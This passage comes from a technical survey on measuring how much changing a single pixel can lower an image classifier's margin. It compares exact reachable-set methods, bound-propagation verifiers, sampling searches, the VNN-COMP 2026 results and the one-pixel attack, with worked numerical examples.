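If the input set is a line segment, most of this record-keeping is unnecessary because each piece has only two corners. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, which finds every point on a segment where the network stops being linear. For a ReLU whose input is Q at one end and R at the other, the breakpoint is at the fraction −Q/(R − Q) of the way from the first end to the second. If this fraction is not between 0 and 1, the ReLU doesn't switch. In the example, the first ReLU's input goes from −0.2 to 0.8 and the second's from −0.6 to 0.4, so the breakpoints are at 0.2 and 0.6.

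At a max-pooling block, the algorithm follows the segment until another value exceeds the current largest one, records that point as a breakpoint and continues from there. After each layer, it repeats the procedure within each smaller segment. The output at any point between two adjacent breakpoints is a weighted average of the outputs at those breakpoints.

ExactLine usually took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, because most ReLUs did not switch along the segment. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their very large max-pooling layers. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the segment from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces. Those segments change every pixel, so a segment that changes only one will probably have fewer pieces.

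Sampling a line at regular intervals is simpler but can miss a narrow region. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested both approaches on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Within a range of distances where the network otherwise advised a weak left turn, ExactLine found a stretch where it advised a strong one, which their sampled plot did not show. In the example network, sampling at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a smallest margin of 0.4, twice the true value.

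The calculation may also be faster for defended networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance in networks trained with PGD or with DiffAI, a method that trains on computed bounds instead of attacks. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is only a side effect of robust training.

The three channels of a colour pixel span a cube of possible values, and a line covers only a small part of it. ExactLine can analyse a line along which one channel varies or all three rise together. The margin drop it finds is exact for that line but only a lower bound on M for the pixel.

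Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska also search along one input at a time, but their method gives an interval containing the minimum margin. It requires a Lipschitz constant K, so that the margin cannot fall faster than K per unit of x. Each evaluated point then limits how low the margin can be nearby, and these limits together form a sawtooth lower bound on the margin. The search evaluates the network at the lowest point of the sawtooth, updates the bound, and repeats until the bound's minimum is close enough to the lowest margin found. With K = 2.5 in the example, the margins at 0 and 1 put the lowest point at x = 0.5, where the bound is −0.25. The margin there is 0.4, and including it raises the bound's minimum to 0.075, so the minimum margin lies between 0.075 and 0.4.

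This search also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid and softmax, which have no linear regions. However, the interval is only correct if K is large enough. To speed up the search, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska estimate K from the slopes between points already evaluated. In the example, the margins at 0 and 1 are equal, so the estimate from them would be 0, and a search that started from these two points could stop at once with a minimum of 1.

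### How many linear regions there are

In the worst case given by Yang and colleagues, a ReLU layer with n units turns one piece into 2ⁿ, because every unit can be on or off independently of the others. For n = 1,000 that number has 302 digits. With a single pixel, most of these combinations cannot occur. A boundary on a line is a point, and 1,000 points divide a line into at most 1,001 intervals. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the general maximum for one layer of n units with d free inputs:

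C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. The formula comes from a theorem about how many regions n flat boundaries can form in d dimensions. For n = 1,000 it gives 1,001 regions with one free input, 500,501 with two and about 167 million with three. A colour pixel can therefore be far more expensive than a grey one in the same network.

Convolution further reduces the maximum number of regions in the first layer. With 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, that layer can have 32,768 units for a CIFAR-10 image, but one pixel affects at most nine positions per filter, or 288 units, so the maximum for three free inputs is about 4 million regions. In later layers, the pixel affects more and more of the units.

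Each added layer can multiply the maximum number of regions, since it can cut every region that the previous layers produced. Two hidden layers of 1,000 units can form about a million regions on a line and 2.8 × 10¹⁶ in a cube. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes a network with one input and four ReLUs per layer in which each added layer multiplies the number of regions by four. Ten such layers, with 40 units in total, have 1,048,576 regions between x = 0 and x = 1.

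Such networks need carefully chosen weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions on random weights, the average number of regions on a line is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line. This should still hold during training if the gradients and biases stay within reasonable limits. The count for a grey pixel in an ordinary network is therefore probably in the thousands at most, which agrees with the results from ExactLine.

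### Running times for one colour pixel

Yang and colleagues computed exact reachable sets for one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image at three values of ε:

| ε | Output pieces | Time in seconds | Pieces per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42,931 | 48.7 | 882 |
| 0.06 | 766,849 | 765.5 | 1,002 |
| 0.10 | 2,722,864 | 2,930.1 | 929 |

The running time is almost proportional to the number of pieces. From the first row to the last, the volume of the cube grows 125-fold and the number of pieces 63-fold. If this trend continued up to ε = 1, there would be roughly a billion pieces, and computing them at the same speed would take more than a week. Yang and colleagues show an exact reachable set for one pixel at ε = 1, which they computed by dividing the input set into parts and processing them in parallel, but they don't give the running time.

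The times in the table are for a single pixel. If every pixel took as long, finding the most sensitive one with certainty would take about 14 hours at ε = 0.02 and 35 days at ε = 0.10 without parallel processing. Yang and colleagues' partial version of the method, which follows only some of the neurons in full, is much faster but can miss outputs.

A pixel in an ordinary image file has finitely many possible colours, so running the network on every allowed colour gives M with less computation. If ε = 0.10 refers to a scale from 0 to 1, each channel can move by up to 25 steps in either direction, which allows at most 51³ = 132,651 colours. Testing them all gives the exact largest margin drop for stored images, with about a twentieth as many evaluations as there are pieces in the table. At ε = 0.02 there are at most 1,331 colours, against 42,931 pieces. The face-lattice method also covers the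 values between the 256 steps, which matter if the image comes from a sensor or from earlier processing that does not round, and it describes the shape of the whole reachable set.

The computed set is exact only if the arithmetic is exact. Computers round numbers, and Sotoudeh and Thakur note that rounding can slightly shift the breakpoints they compute, though they found the errors to be small in practice. Such errors hardly affect the size of a margin drop, but they can affect the label if the smallest margin is very close to zero.

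### What happens as the number of free inputs grows

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how the cost of an exact answer depends on the number of free inputs d. Their algorithm resembles the face-lattice method but stores each region as a list of inequalities instead of corners. It cuts the regions layer by layer and then finds the maximum on each by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear function within flat boundaries. For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, and at most n units per hidden layer, the running time is at most

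n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N)

where poly(N) is a polynomial in the number of bits needed to describe the problem. To find the smallest margin, one can apply the algorithm to zⱼ − z_y for each wrong class j. When ℓ and d do not change, the total time is polynomial in the size of the network. This is the case for a single pixel in networks of a given depth, although the exponent for a colour pixel is three times that for a grey one.

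Froese and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles require exponential time. The proof turns a graph problem into the problem of finding a network's maximum output. Suppose each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The network has one input per colour, which selects a node of that colour. Its output has one term for each selected node and one for each connection between selected nodes. With k = 3, the maximum output is 6 if such nodes exist and at most 5 otherwise. Each additional colour adds an input, and the search becomes harder at the rate the running time above suggests. Approximating the maximum to within a constant factor is just as hard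 in the worst case.

With three inputs and a fixed number of layers, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues show that if the number of layers can grow without limit, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. Their construction encodes many choices as the successive digits of one number. The first layers extract the digits one by one, and the remaining layers check whether the choices satisfy a logical formula. A single grey pixel in a very deep network could therefore, in principle, be as hard to analyse as many inputs in a shallow one.

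This result also applies to the sawtooth search of Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, even though its running time does not depend directly on the number of neurons. The number of evaluations it needs can grow in proportion to K, and K can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Networks built for such proofs have precisely chosen weights, but adding a little random noise to the weights does not always make the problem easy. Soltanalian shows that, in networks with one hidden layer and base weights between −1 and 1, the problem remains hard after every weight and bias receives independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. This result relies on the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently. The construction needs more inputs as the problem grows, so it does not apply to a colour pixel, which always has three inputs.

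## Bounds and estimates when exact computation is too slow

An approximate method is useful for measuring robustness only if we know the direction of its error. An over-approximation contains every output in the reachable set and possibly others, so its smallest margin is at most the true minimum. An under-approximation contains only reachable outputs, so its smallest margin is at least the true minimum. For the largest margin drop M, an over-approximation gives an upper bound and an under-approximation gives a lower bound. In *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) compute both approximations for the same network, which bounds the true set from outside and inside.

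In the example network, the smallest margin over all valid pixel values is 0.2, so M is 0.8. The approximate methods below give values from −0.6 to 1 for that minimum.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest over-approximation keeps only the lowest and highest values of each unit. With x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU's output, h₁, ranges from 0 to 0.8, and the second's, h₂, from 0 to 0.4. The margin is 1 − 2h₁ + 4h₂, so its lower bound is 1 − 2(0.8) + 4(0) = −0.6. This is a false alarm, because the network labels every valid image correctly. No pixel value gives a margin of −0.6, since h₁ is highest only at x = 1 and h₂ is lowest only when x is at most 0.6.

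The error depends on the size of the input set. If the pixel starts at 0.1 and ε = 0.3, its value never exceeds 0.4 and the second ReLU always outputs zero, so interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of 0.6.

The error also varies between networks, which can distort comparisons. Another network, with zA = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.1) and zB = 0, has a largest margin drop of 0.45 from the same starting value. Interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.45 for this network but 1.6 for the example network, a ratio of 3.6 when the true ratio is 1.8. Proving that one network has a smaller drop than another requires an upper bound for the first that is below a lower bound for the second.

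### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope is a set with a centre and several directions, called generators, along which a point may move independently within fixed limits. Because different units can share a generator, a zonotope records that they depend on the same pixel. The range from 0 to 1 becomes x = 0.5 + 0.5β₁, where β₁ lies between −1 and 1. Linear layers transform zonotopes exactly, but a ReLU that may switch introduces an error, which the usual method covers with a new generator. In the example this gives

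h₁ = 0.32 + 0.4β₁ + 0.08β₂ and h₂ = 0.08 + 0.2β₁ + 0.12β₃

and the margin becomes 0.68 − 0.16β₂ + 0.48β₃. The terms in β₁ cancel, which interval arithmetic cannot achieve. The lower bound is 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04, enough to prove that the label never changes.

Kopetzki and Günnemann obtain tighter sets by splitting a zonotope according to the signs of the ReLU inputs and enclosing each part in a smaller zonotope. In the example, three combinations of signs occur, and enclosing the three parts gives margins from 0.2 to 1.4, so the lower end is exact. The number of parts can double with every ReLU that may switch, so Kopetzki and Günnemann limit the number of zonotopes for larger networks.

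Linear bound propagation instead places each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines through all the layers produces one linear function of the pixel that lies below the margin everywhere in the input set, and another that lies above it. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial, explains that the minimum of such a function then has a closed formula. CROWN and DeepPoly are two well-known methods of this kind.

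For the example network, the lower function is

1 − 1.6x + 4α(x − 0.6)

where α is the slope of the line below the second ReLU. DeepPoly and the usual version of CROWN set α to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. Here that is 0, and the bound is −0.6, no better than with intervals. With α = 0.4 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.04. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an imperfect search can make the result looser but not wrong.

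### Branch and bound

If a bound is too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each part separately. It discards the parts whose lower bound is above zero and splits the rest again.

The problem can also be split by pixel value. Everett describes a method that samples some outputs, then splits only the parts whose computed bounds extend beyond the sampled range. In the example, sampling x at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives margins from 0.4 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives the same range on the half from 0 to 0.5, so this half needs no further work. On the other half, it still gives a lower bound of −0.6. Repeatedly halving the parts whose lower bound is not yet positive produces six parts in total and proves that the margin is at least 0.125.

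Division by ReLU is more efficient here. If the verifier treats the cases x ≤ 0.6 and x ≥ 0.6 separately, the second ReLU is off in one and on in the other. Linear bounds then give the exact minimum, 0.2, in both cases. In a large network, dividing at every ReLU would eventually recover all the linear regions of the exact method. Good bounds reduce the computation by making many of these divisions unnecessary.

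Dividing the range of input values works well for a single colour pixel, because halving the range of each of its three channels creates only eight parts. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² parts. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, divides the inputs for small problems and the ReLUs for larger networks.

Verifiers usually answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the margin can fall below zero. To measure M, one can replace zero with a threshold t and search for the largest t for which the verifier can prove that the margin cannot fall below t. If the verifier runs out of time, the last proven threshold still gives an upper bound on M.

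### Where verifiers stand in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on common problems with fixed time limits. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the main track, which had 3,373 problems:

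| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without dividing the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. Part of the difference is because SuperSimple entered 17 benchmarks and the winner entered 24. Still, the results suggest that finding errors is often easy and that proofs benefit most from branch and bound.

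Verification over large input sets remains difficult. For one new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases unsolved, including 14.33% of those for one CIFAR-10 network. These tests allow every pixel to change. When only one pixel can change, far fewer inputs vary, so current verifiers should do better, but the competition results do not measure this directly.

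### Searches that can miss outputs

The simplest under-approximation is to run the network on some of the allowed images. In the example, sampling at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a margin of 0.4, which proves that M is at least 0.6, but the drop could be larger between the samples.

SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entrant, reports that a property holds if its samples and local searches find no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they are not proofs. Of such a tool's results, only the counterexamples are certain.

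The fast method of Yang and colleagues tracks whole sets of images instead of single ones. It ranks the neurons in each layer by the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron's input and fully splits sets at only a chosen share of them, called the relaxation factor. When any other ReLU cuts a set in two, the method keeps the part with more corners and discards the other. Max-pooling layers have a similar rule. Every output that remains is reachable, but the discarded parts may contain the worst output.

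These are the results for one colour pixel of a CIFAR-10 image:

| Relaxation factor | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 124 sets, 5.3 s | 126 sets, 5.2 s | 143 sets, 5.2 s |
| 0.2 | 1,602 sets, 8.6 s | 6,409 sets, 16.3 s | 11,445 sets, 24.2 s |
| 0.4 | 4,109 sets, 12.5 s | 22,902 sets, 37.0 s | 44,986 sets, 66.4 s |
| 0.6 | 14,274 sets, 23.7 s | 95,929 sets, 115.5 s | 223,970 sets, 268.3 s |
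| 0.8 | 22,449 sets, 32.3 s | 261,140 sets, 289.5 s | 835,045 sets, 968.7 s |

At ε = 0.10, a factor of 0.01 makes the calculation about 560 times as fast as exact computation but keeps only one set in 19,000. Yang and colleagues judge from plots that even this factor reproduces the outline of the reachable set well. However, M depends on a single extreme point, and they do not measure how much the fast method's smallest margin differs from the true one.

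In the example network, the method can keep the wrong half. At the starting value of 0.1 both ReLUs are off, so both gradients are 0 and the ReLUs tie in the ranking. If the method fully splits only the second ReLU, the first cuts the line at x = 0.2 into two halves with two corners each, so the number of corners gives no reason to prefer either. Keeping the half from 0 to 0.2 gives a minimum of 1 and misses the drop, while keeping the other half gives the exact minimum of 0.2. For a grey pixel, the two halves have the same number of corners at every cut. For a colour pixel the numbers can differ, but the half with more corners may not contain the lowest margin.

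The short computing time makes it possible to search many pixels. With a factor of 0.01 and ε = 1, processing one pixel took about 2 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network and about 25 seconds on VGG16, a larger network for ImageNet. At that rate, covering every pixel would take about 34 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and about two weeks for a 224 × 224 image, the usual size for VGG16.

### Turning samples into a proof

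A bound on the slope limits how far the margin can fall between samples. In the example, the slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value. On a grid with a spacing of 0.25, the lowest margin is 0.4, at x = 0.5. Every valid value of x lies within 0.125 of a grid point, so the margin can fall at most 0.25 below 0.4, and its minimum is at least 0.15.

The saw-tooth search of Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, whose tool is called DeepGO, makes better use of the samples. Between two neighbouring samples a and b, a slope bound K implies that the margin cannot fall below

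(m(a) + m(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

On the grid above, the lowest limit lies between 0.5 and 0.75. It is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, which is the exact minimum.

For a colour pixel, DeepGO nests three such searches, searching over green for each red value it tries and over blue for each green value. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska show that the errors of the nested searches only add up. The number of evaluations grows much faster, with 20 per channel requiring 8,000 in total.

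All of this requires a valid K, which can be obtained by multiplying bounds for the individual layers. In the example, the first layer has a factor of 1 and the last layer a factor of 2 + 4 = 6, so K = 6 is valid but three times as large as necessary. With this K, 21 grid points spaced 0.05 apart prove that the minimum is at least 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. In deep networks the product can be so large that the search becomes impractical.

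When DeepGO estimates K from its samples, it multiplies the steepest slope found so far by a factor above 1. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska argue that this does not compromise convergence, because the estimate exceeds the true K in the limit. But the search stops after finitely many steps, and the argument assumes that the samples eventually fill the whole range, which happens only if the estimate is large enough to keep the search sampling everywhere.

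In the example, samples at 0 and 1 give an estimated slope of 0, which can end the search with a minimum of 1. The error is less extreme with samples at 0, 0.3 and 1, where the margins are 1, 0.8 and 1. With a factor of 1.1, the estimated K is 0.73 and the estimated lower limit is 0.64, far above the true minimum. A search that tolerates a gap of 0.2 between this limit and the lowest margin found would stop there. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would go on to sample at about x = 0.51, find the steep slope and correct its estimate. An estimated slope can therefore help a search find the minimum, but it cannot prove that the search has found it.

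The same estimate appears in DeepAgn, a later tool that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) present in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*. DeepAgn works without access to the network's weights, so it can analyse many types of network but cannot calculate K from the weights. Without a separately known limit on the slope, no finite number of samples can rule out a narrow dip between them.

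### The guarantee of L0-TRE

L0-TRE, a tool by Ruan, Wu and colleagues, evaluates all pixels on a grid in parallel and records the largest fall in the correct class's confidence for each pixel. It then checks whether the change that caused the largest fall overall also changes the image's label. If it doesn't, the tool reports that no single-pixel change can cause an error. On a network for MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, this took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

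Ruan, Wu and colleagues prove that the grid error is at most K times half the spacing, but their proof of the safety guarantee leaves this error out. For example, a variant of the example network with zB = 0.3 makes errors between x = 0.55 and x = 0.65. A grid at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives margins of 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which are all positive, so L0-TRE would report that the label is safe. Moving the grid would only change which errors it misses. The guarantee holds only if the lowest grid margin exceeds the bound on the grid error, which is 0.25 here. The original example network meets this condition because its lowest grid margin is 0.4.

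Ruan, Wu and colleagues used a grid spacing of 0.25 for the small MNIST network. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so at this spacing the error bound no longer restricts the confidence once K reaches 8. This problem does not arise if the grid contains all 256 grey levels and only stored images matter.

The proof has another gap, which a finer grid does not close. It assumes that if any single-pixel change alters the label, the one that lowers confidence the most does. This assumption fails in the three-class example given earlier for subspace sensitivity, where one pixel causes the larger fall in confidence but only the other changes the label. L0-TRE checks the first pixel, finds the label unchanged and misses the error at the second. Checking the margin at every grid point would fix this without further evaluations of the network.

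These are the results for the example network when the pixel starts at 0.1:

| Method | Value for the smallest margin | What follows for M |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.6 | at most 1.6 |
| DeepPoly or standard CROWN | −0.6 | at most 1.6 |
| Zonotope, or linear bounds with the best slope | 0.04 | at most 0.96 |
| Linear bounds after one division | 0.2 | exactly 0.8 |
| Grid of 0.25 with K = 2 | 0.15 | at most 0.85 |
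| Samples at 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.4 | at least 0.6 |
| Saw-tooth search with slope estimated from 0 and 1 | 1 | at least 0 |

### A test on one sensitive pixel

Yang and colleagues compared their exact method with six others on 100 CIFAR-10 images, varying one sensitive pixel of each. NNV is a verifier with an exact and an approximate mode. Deepzono uses zonotopes, and RefineZono and RefinePoly add more expensive calculations to the zonotope and DeepPoly methods. Each entry gives the numbers of images proved safe, proved unsafe and left undecided (including timeouts), followed by the total time in seconds:

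| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, exact | 78 / 22 / 0; 5,241 | 35 / 65 / 0; 7,549 | 13 / 83 / 4; 16,135 | 5 / 87 / 8; 22,835 |
| NNV, exact | 77 / 22 / 1; 27,335 | 3 / 5 / 91; 131,138 | out of memory | out of memory |
| NNV, approximate | 66 / 0 / 34; 2,303 | 0 / 0 / 100; 29,738 | 0 / 0 / 100; 193,907 | 0 / 0 / 100; no exact time |
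| Deepzono | 76 / 0 / 24; 1,552 | 0 / 0 / 100; 2,077 | 0 / 0 / 100; 3,079 | 0 / 0 / 100; 3,935 |
| RefineZono | 76 / 0 / 24; 1,754 | 0 / 0 / 100; 2,383 | 0 / 0 / 100; 3,382 | 0 / 0 / 100; 4,224 |
| DeepPoly | 75 / 0 / 25; 76,019 | 5 / 0 / 95; 76,720 | 0 / 0 / 100; 76,369 | 0 / 0 / 100; 75,887 |
| RefinePoly | 77 / 0 / 23; 146,763 | 10 / 0 / 90; 186,558 | 0 / 0 / 100; 198,058 | 0 / 0 / 100; 219,365 |

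Of the 90 images that RefinePoly left undecided at ε = 0.05, 65 are unsafe. No over-approximation can prove those safe, but an attack might have found the errors quickly. RefinePoly verified 10 of the 35 safe images (29%), compared with 77 of 78 at ε = 0.01. This decline fits the general rule in Everett's tutorial that linear bounds become looser as the input set grows.

The exact method was also faster than RefinePoly. At ε = 0.05, it took about 75 seconds per image, while RefinePoly took 31 minutes. This advantage depends on having few free inputs, and the test predates current verifiers. Leading tools now use attacks and a full branch-and-bound search, which the approximate methods in the test did not.

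Yang and colleagues write that their method verified all images in the test within the limit of one hour each, but their results include four timeouts at ε = 0.10 and eight at ε = 0.15. Eight timeouts would take 28,800 seconds, more than the reported total for all 100 images. The failure rates are also surprisingly high. A change of at most 0.05 in one pixel caused errors in 65% of the images, while Su and colleagues, who allowed the pixel to take any colour, changed the label of at most 35.20% of theirs. The two studies used different networks, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how they selected the images or whether they rescaled the pixel values. The test is therefore better evidence about the relative strength of the methods than about how often changing one pixel causes a misclassification.

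### Rounding errors and software faults

Rounding can also invalidate a proof based on bounds. If zB is 0.2 in the example, the exact margin at x = 0.6 is 0. Standard 64-bit arithmetic gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ if it subtracts zB last, and about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ if it subtracts zB before the ReLU term. Graphics processors often use 32-bit numbers, whose rounding errors are about half a billion times as large, and a deep network accumulates many of these errors. A verifier and the program that later runs the network can therefore get different results for an image close to the decision boundary.

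VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct, since one tool might prove the original property while another found an error just outside the limits. The organisers now require the altered input to respect its limits exactly, and they recompute the output with one fixed program. If the output misses the condition for an error by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. The fixed program also rounds its calculations, so the results in the closest cases still depend on the software.

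Faults in the verifiers can cause much larger errors. In the main track of 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them for submission. Vibecheck had no incorrect answers, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

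Such counts can miss false proofs, because the correct answer to a hard problem is often unknown. The organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two benchmarks address this weakness. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles written as neural networks, all with known answers, and half of them are solvable.

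Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a claim that none exists requires a record of the proof. Ladner and colleagues list such records as a longer-term goal for the competition. Meanwhile, sampling can catch some errors. If a sampled image has a margin clearly below the claimed minimum, the verifier or its arithmetic is wrong. ACT, another entrant, compares its bounds with sampled outputs this way. The check is especially strong for a single pixel, because a program can test every stored colour within a small ε.

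## How the measure relates to scores based on attacks

The usual score for an attack is the share of images that it makes a network misclassify, while the largest margin drop is a difference in logits. The original margin connects the two. A change to pixel p can make the network misclassify a correctly classified image x₀ exactly when M(p, ε) exceeds m(x₀), so the image withstands every single-pixel change when

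max M(p, ε) over all pixels p ≤ m(x₀)

The single-pixel robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that meet this condition. The corresponding condition for changes to all input values, given in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), is that the smallest difference between the correct class's logit and any other logit must be positive. If the drop equals the margin, two classes tie at the worst colour, and the label depends on how the program breaks ties.

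Attack papers often report a success rate s among the images the network originally classifies correctly. If the network's accuracy on unaltered images is a, its robust accuracy on the same test images is at most a(1 − s). For example, if a network has 90% accuracy and an attack succeeds on 20% of the correctly classified images, the network's robust accuracy is at most 72%.

### Lower and upper bounds on the drop

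An attack returns an altered image x′ from the input set, and the largest drop must be at least as large as the drop on that image. An over-approximation gives a number L that the margin cannot fall below. Together they bound the largest margin drop:

m(x₀) − m(x′) ≤ M(p, ε) ≤ m(x₀) − L

If the attack's lower bound exceeds the original margin m(x₀), the attack has found an error. If the upper bound is at most m(x₀), no error exists at this pixel. Otherwise, the bounds don't show whether an error exists. In the example network, sampling at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a lower bound of 0.6, and the zonotope gives an upper bound of 0.96. Because 0.96 is below the original margin of 1, no error exists at this pixel. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.6, which is too high to rule out an error.

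For robust accuracy the order reverses, because larger drops mean fewer robust images:

share proved robust ≤ single-pixel robust accuracy ≤ share that survives the attack

An exact calculation at one pixel gives the true M for that pixel, but only a lower bound on the maximum over all pixels. Like an attack, it can show that an image is vulnerable, because an error at any one pixel is enough, but it can't show that the image is safe. Proving a CIFAR-10 image safe requires an upper bound at each of its 1,024 pixels.

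### The one-pixel attack

The attack of Su and colleagues uses differential evolution, a search method that gradually improves a population of candidates without using gradients. Each candidate consists of five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue values. On CIFAR-10 the search runs as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates, with random positions and with colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
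2. For each candidate, create a child from three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c by the rule a + 0.5(b − c).
3. Run the network on the image with the child's pixel inserted. The child replaces its parent if it gives a lower probability for the correct class or, in a targeted attack, a higher probability for a chosen wrong class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations.

If the red values of a, b and c are 200, 120 and 60, the child's red value is 200 + 0.5 × 60 = 230. As the candidates become more alike, the differences between them shrink and the search takes smaller steps. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign between b and c, but they call the rule the usual one, which subtracts.)

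A full run evaluates the network about 40,000 times, so it tests only a tiny fraction of the roughly 17 billion single-pixel variants of an image this size. The search also compares candidates by the probability of a single class rather than by the margin. In an untargeted attack, a child that doesn't cause an error can therefore replace a parent that does, if the child gives the correct class a lower probability, as in the three-class example given earlier for subspace sensitivity.

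Su and colleagues tested three networks on two versions of CIFAR-10. The version from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, contains rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images, some with random bad pixels. They also tried a random search on this version. These are the success rates, all for undefended networks from 2017 or earlier:

| Network | Kaggle version, differential evolution | Kaggle version, random search | Standard version, differential evolution |
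|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The three networks rank differently in each column. With random search, VGG16 appears far more robust than the others, but differential evolution shows that most of the images it was tested on are vulnerable too. Su and colleagues describe 100 random tries per image but also state that both searches used 80,000 evaluations, so it is unclear whether the comparison was fair. Either way, a low success rate may reflect a poor search rather than a robust network.

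The two versions of CIFAR-10 also differ in what counts as a successful attack. On the Kaggle version, Su and colleagues included images that the network had already misclassified and treated the label it had given them as correct. Those rates therefore measure how often the label changed, not how much accuracy fell. On the standard version, they used only correctly classified images, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* does, and these rates fit the formula a(1 − s).

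On the three networks, successful attacks changed the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 of the 255 steps per channel, or roughly half the range. A reachability measure with ε = 0.1 leaves out most changes of this size, so it can correctly find no error for an image that the attack makes the network misclassify. A fair comparison needs the same limit for both, so the measure would have to allow any valid colour, as this attack does.

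### Testing every pixel

A more systematic approach is to examine the pixels one by one. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepCheck, a tool that rewrites a ReLU network as an ordinary program in which each ReLU is an if-statement. DeepCheck treats one pixel's value as unknown and keeps the others fixed. It then uses a constraint solver to search for a valid pixel value that gives a wrong class the highest logit while every ReLU stays on or off as it was for the original image.

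Gopinath and colleagues applied this to all 784 pixels of each of ten MNIST images, one per digit, using a small network with 92% accuracy. Every image had at least one attackable pixel. The images of a 2, a 3 and a 6 had one each, and the image of a 7 had 47. In total, 126 of the 7,840 pixels (1.6%) were attackable, and they lay on or close to the strokes of the digits.

These counts are lower bounds because DeepCheck searches only the original image's linear region. If zB is 0.3 in the example network, errors occur between x = 0.55 and x = 0.65. The region that contains the original image ends at x = 0.2, so DeepCheck would report that the pixel is not attackable. An exact reachable set covers all the regions and would include these errors.

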